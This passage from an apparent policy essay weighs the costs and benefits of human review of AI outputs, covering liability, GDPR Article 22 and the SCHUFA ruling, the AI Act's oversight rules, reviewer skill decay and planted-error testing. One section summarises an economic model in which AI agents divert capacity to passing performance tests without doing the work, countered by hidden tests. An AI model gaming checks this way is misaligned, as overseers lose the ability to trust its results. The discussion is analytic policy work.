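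A firm that uses AI without checking it keeps the savings, while the risk falls partly on everyone else. Careful competitors have higher costs, so they may lose business to careless ones. Catalini and colleagues expect this problem to grow as cheaper AI leaves more work unchecked. They call it the "Trojan Horse" externality because the AI's output scores well on whatever the firm measures but may fail to do what people wanted. They recommend liability rules that make firms pay for rare, large losses, and they recommend treating the tools and reliable data needed for checking as public goods.

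Unlike a rule that requires review, liability lets a firm that pays for all the harm it does choose whichever mix of sampling, triggers and better AI prevents the most harm for the money. But liability works badly if victims can't trace the harm to the AI, or if the firm can't pay. A start-up with $1 million that does $50 million of damage loses at most $1 million. Compulsory insurance would help when firms can't pay, since insurers have reason to ask how a firm checks its AI. Where neither liability nor insurance works, a direct requirement to check is easier to justify.

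Firms check too little in some models, but not in all of them. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) describes an economy in which each firm's AI agent divides its computing capacity between useful work and an unauthorised task, such as passing performance tests without doing the job. The chance of an economy-wide loss rises as agents divert more capacity to the unauthorised task. Owners can make that task less rewarding by paying for verification, such as hidden tests, but doubling the intensity of verification quadruples its cost.

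Each owner ignores its own agent's effect on the economy-wide risk, which pushes owners toward buying too little verification. But verification also raises wages, because when every firm verifies more, agents do more useful work and firms compete harder for the same workers. Higher wages make useful AI work less profitable, so agents divert more capacity than the owners had expected, and each owner gets less for its money. If there were no economy-wide risk, people would be better off if all firms verified slightly less. With that risk, whether firms should verify more or less depends on which effect is larger.

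In Pinter's model, people would also be better off if firms spent a little less on AI capacity and used the money for verification. Better control makes up for the smaller amount of AI, so useful output stays about the same while the risk falls.

The wage effect matters only when a large part of the economy changes its behaviour at once. If one company stops having doctors read prescription renewals, wages hardly move, and the harm falls on its patients. For a single service, the simpler argument about who bears the harm is a better guide.

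### A right to a human decision

Someone whose loan application fails may want to explain their circumstances to a person, even if the refusal was correct. This has no value in the running example, because there was no error to catch.

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), reproduced in GDPR.eu's *Automated individual decision-making, including profiling*, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The lawyer Thomas Helbing's *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)* describes this as a prohibition, so it protects even people who have never heard of it. He connects it with human dignity and the idea that nobody should become the mere object of a machine's decision.

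The prohibition has three exceptions. An organisation can let an AI decide alone if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision, according to the text in Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making*.

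Article 22 requires a person to take part in every significant decision only when no exception applies. Under the contract and consent exceptions, a person has to step in only when someone asks, much as with complaints under the Digital Services Act. If 3% of customers ask and a person redoes each of their cases for $20, these reviews add an average of 60 cents per task, compared with $12 for checking everything. But people who don't know they can ask, or can't spare the time, won't do so.

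A company can't always avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by leaving the last step to a person. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that someone will meet their payments and passes this score to lenders, who make the final decision. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when making, carrying out or ending a contract, as quoted by the law firm Michalsons. This was the Court's first interpretation of Article 22, according to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023).

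The lawyer Ruth Boardman explains in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that the ruling means both the scoring agency and the lender have duties under Article 22. The Court sent the case back to a German court to decide whether a national exemption allowed the scoring, rather than banning it.

"Draws strongly" is a matter of degree. A lender whose staff weigh the score against other evidence is presumably safer than one whose staff almost always follow it. But as with the radiologists and Doctronic's doctors, frequent agreement doesn't show whether the staff are thinking. A lender could collect better evidence by recording what else its staff considered and how often this changed the outcome.

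The EU may loosen Article 22. The digital rights group EDRi (2026) says a European Commission proposal would turn the prohibition into a conditional permission. It would also let a company treat automation as necessary for a contract even where a person could make the same decision. An early draft from the Council, which represents the member states, appeared to drop this change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The Council agreed its negotiating position in October 2026 but still had to negotiate with the other EU institutions, White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*.

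### The ability to step in

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the European Commission's *AI Act*, high-risk systems include some that sort job applications, mark exams or score credit. An overseer must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice when something is wrong, override an output and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

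Neither article generally requires a person to check every output. An employer could let an AI sort 5,000 applications, have someone examine a sample and the doubtful cases, and give that person the power to reverse any result or halt the process. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd, where two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exemptions for policing and border control. Article 22 of the GDPR, which applies alongside the AI Act, may still require an employer to involve a person in each decision.

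These rules are not yet in force. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists start dates of 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Legislators postponed both dates in 2026, partly because the technical standards were late.

Gan and Gan point out in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) that the Act doesn't specify how overseers should stay competent once AI does the routine work. An employer could appoint an experienced recruiter in 2027 who, by 2030, might not have assessed an application without AI since being appointed.

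### Skills that fade without practice

Gan and Gan model an organisation whose staff review work with the help of an automated checker that sometimes fails. Staff lose some skill in each period and gain it through practice and training. Practice is expensive because people work more slowly than AI, so the organisation weighs that cost against the errors skilled staff would catch.

The model adds up the evidence that helps a reviewer tell right outputs from wrong ones. In one example, the reviewer gets 0.25 units from basic knowledge, 2.46 from trained skill and 6.25 from the automated checker, or 8.96 in total. The square root of the total is the number of standard deviations that separate right and wrong outputs as the reviewer sees them, here about 3. A reviewer who wrongly flags 5% of correct outputs then detects 91.1% of the errors. If the checker fails, the total drops to 2.71 and the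 reviewer detects only 50%.

A better checker makes practice less worthwhile, because another hour of practice prevents very few errors when the checker and the staff already catch nearly all of them. The table shows the results when the organisation chooses the cheapest policy, counting all the harm from its errors.

| Automated checker | Routine work kept for practice | Errors detected with the checker | Errors detected when it first fails | Errors detected ten periods later |
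|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Medium | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Strong | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

Over a long period, including the failures, the organisation with the strong checker misses 8.8% of errors, compared with 15.0% for the organisation with the weak one, so it isn't being careless. But its staff can't take over when the checker fails, which may be when people need them most. The problem is worse if outsiders bear the harm. With the medium checker, an organisation that pays for only 30% of the harm keeps so little skill that its staff detect 23% of errors when the checker fails, instead of 50%.

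Retraining that starts after a failure comes too late to protect the first decisions. If staff lose 10% of their skill each period and new training takes four periods to help, they must begin with 37% more skill than the job requires to keep meeting that requirement until the training takes effect.

These results are simulated, and how quickly real reviewers lose their skill is uncertain. Gan and Gan cite a study at several medical centres of colonoscopy, a procedure in which doctors look for growths that can turn into cancer. After the centres introduced AI assistance, doctors found such growths in 22.4% of procedures done without AI, down from 28.4% before. The study was observational, so differences between patients may explain some of the fall. Among 126 airline pilots, recent flying practice predicted skill at a manual landing approach better than total experience did.

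A firm should therefore have people do some of the work themselves, even when the AI would do it more cheaply. Regulators in other fields already require a minimum amount of hands-on work. An American nuclear reactor operator must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts each quarter to keep a license active, and an airline pilot needs three take-offs and landings within 90 days.

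Keeping reviewers in practice can be cheap. Suppose ten reviewers supervise 10,000 tasks a month, and each does 20 of them without seeing the AI's answer. At $19.50 more per task than the AI, this costs $3,900 a month, or 39 cents per output. Approving the AI's answers is much weaker practice, so a firm could pay for full review and its reviewers could still lose the skill. Nobody knows whether 20 tasks would be enough, so the firm should test its reviewers without the AI from time to time. It could use simulations for rare, dangerous cases.

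Some services don't need such a reserve. If a film recommendation service loses its automated checker, the company can switch off recommendations until the checker works again. But a hospital can't turn patients away for a month while doctors relearn how to read scans.

A firm may also have little reason to maintain skills, because the people it trains can leave for competitors. Catalini and colleagues add the "Codifier's Curse", in which experts who turn their knowledge into training data for AI reduce the demand for their own work. A profession may therefore have to set a minimum amount of practice for everyone.

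### Can required oversight make things worse?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He argues that people mostly can't do what these policies expect of them, and that the policies then make faulty systems look acceptable. An agency can answer criticism of its algorithm by pointing to the person who is supposed to catch the mistakes. When a mistake gets through, the agency and the vendor can blame that person.

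The evidence on catch rates supports the first part of this argument. Suppose an agency would refuse to use an AI that wrongly rejects 4% of benefit claims. A reviewer who catches 13.6% of those errors, the same share that testers caught in Anthropic's permission experiment, would lower the rate to about 3.5%. Such a small drop is hardly a reason for the agency to change its mind, even if the assurance that a person reviews every decision makes the AI sound acceptable.

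McClune (2026) makes a similar complaint about the new European rules in *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop*. The Act calls for someone with the authority to override the system, but McClune argues that companies penalise that person and that nobody has settled who it should be. McClune also cites a report that several contractors who grade AI answers for OpenAI lost their jobs for having AI do the work. This is an opinion piece with a few examples, so it doesn't show how common these problems are. But a reviewer whose manager counts completed cases has a clear reason not to override anything.

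One reply to Green is that oversight has purposes besides catching errors. A person who hears an appeal can consider facts the AI never had and explain the decision, even if they would be very bad at spotting one error in a thousand outputs. Green's argument is therefore weaker against a right to human intervention than against a rule that someone must approve every output.

Green would have an agency first justify using the algorithm at all, then produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit both to public scrutiny before going ahead. He doesn't propose simply abolishing the oversight requirement. Defenders of oversight can also point out that abolishing it wouldn't improve the algorithm, and that the agency might keep using it with nobody able to stop it. Putting the burden of proof on the agency seems right to me, because it keeps oversight that works and stops agencies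 from using ineffective oversight as an excuse to adopt an algorithm.

An agency or firm can gather this evidence by planting errors. In the running example, full review with planted errors can be the cheapest arrangement only if reviewers catch more than about 50% of errors, and even then only for some levels of harm. If reviewers catch 70 of 100 planted errors, their true catch rate is probably between 60% and 78%, which is above that minimum. If they catch 14 of 20, the range is about 48% to 86%, so the true rate could still be below the minimum. The test must also include correct outputs, as Gan and Gan note, because otherwise a reviewer who rejected everything would get a perfect score. With one planted error for every 20 real outputs, planting 100 errors requires 2,100 checks, which cost $25,200.

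A good test result before launch doesn't guarantee that oversight will keep working. Reviewers who know about a test may concentrate harder, and their attention and skill can decline over the following months, so the company has to keep planting errors to test them after launch. To keep reviewers from becoming scapegoats, the law could hold the company responsible for missed errors unless it gave reviewers enough time, information and authority to catch them.

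### People who would otherwise get nothing

Requiring review, or proof that review works, can also keep a useful service from people who have no alternative. The running example has compared the AI with a person who does the task for $20, but someone who can't afford that would otherwise get no help at all.

Suppose an AI writes letters for tenants who want their deposits back, with the same costs and error rates as in the running example. A correct letter is worth $50 to a tenant on average, and a wrong one leaves the tenant $550 worse off than sending no letter. If tenants pay what the service costs, the average tenant gains $25.50 without review and $29.74 with full review. Review is worth paying for, but it raises the price from $0.50 to $13.06. If the higher price drives away more than about one tenant in seven, and those tenants have no other help, a rule requiring full review leaves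 tenants worse off overall than no review would.

The result depends on how much harm a wrong letter does and who bears it. If a wrong letter left a tenant more than about $1,190 worse off, the unreviewed service would do more harm than good on average, and withholding it would protect people. A tenant who understands the risk can reasonably accept it in return for a cheap letter, but a neighbour who would suffer from the mistake hasn't agreed to that risk.

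Regulators can easily overlook people who go without a prescription because of a rule about AI. A patient harmed by a wrong prescription may complain or sue, while someone who never got one is unlikely to blame the rule. Utah's officials considered these people when they decided not to require full medical records from Doctronic's patients, since many adults have no regular doctor. The state medical board's concern about outdated treatment is just as real, so the choice depends on how many patients would otherwise go without their medicine and how many would have seen a doctor. Catalini and colleagues think AI could eventually make some public services cheap enough for everyone, which would make unnecessary restrictions more harmful.

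If 10,000 tenants a month would gain $25.50 each, delaying the launch to test oversight costs them $255,000 a month, about ten times the price of the planted-error test. The company could instead launch with full review, plant errors in the letters reviewers check from the first day, and reduce review only if the results justify it. A government or charity could pay for the checks during that period, so that the poorest tenants don't have to choose between an unchecked letter and none.
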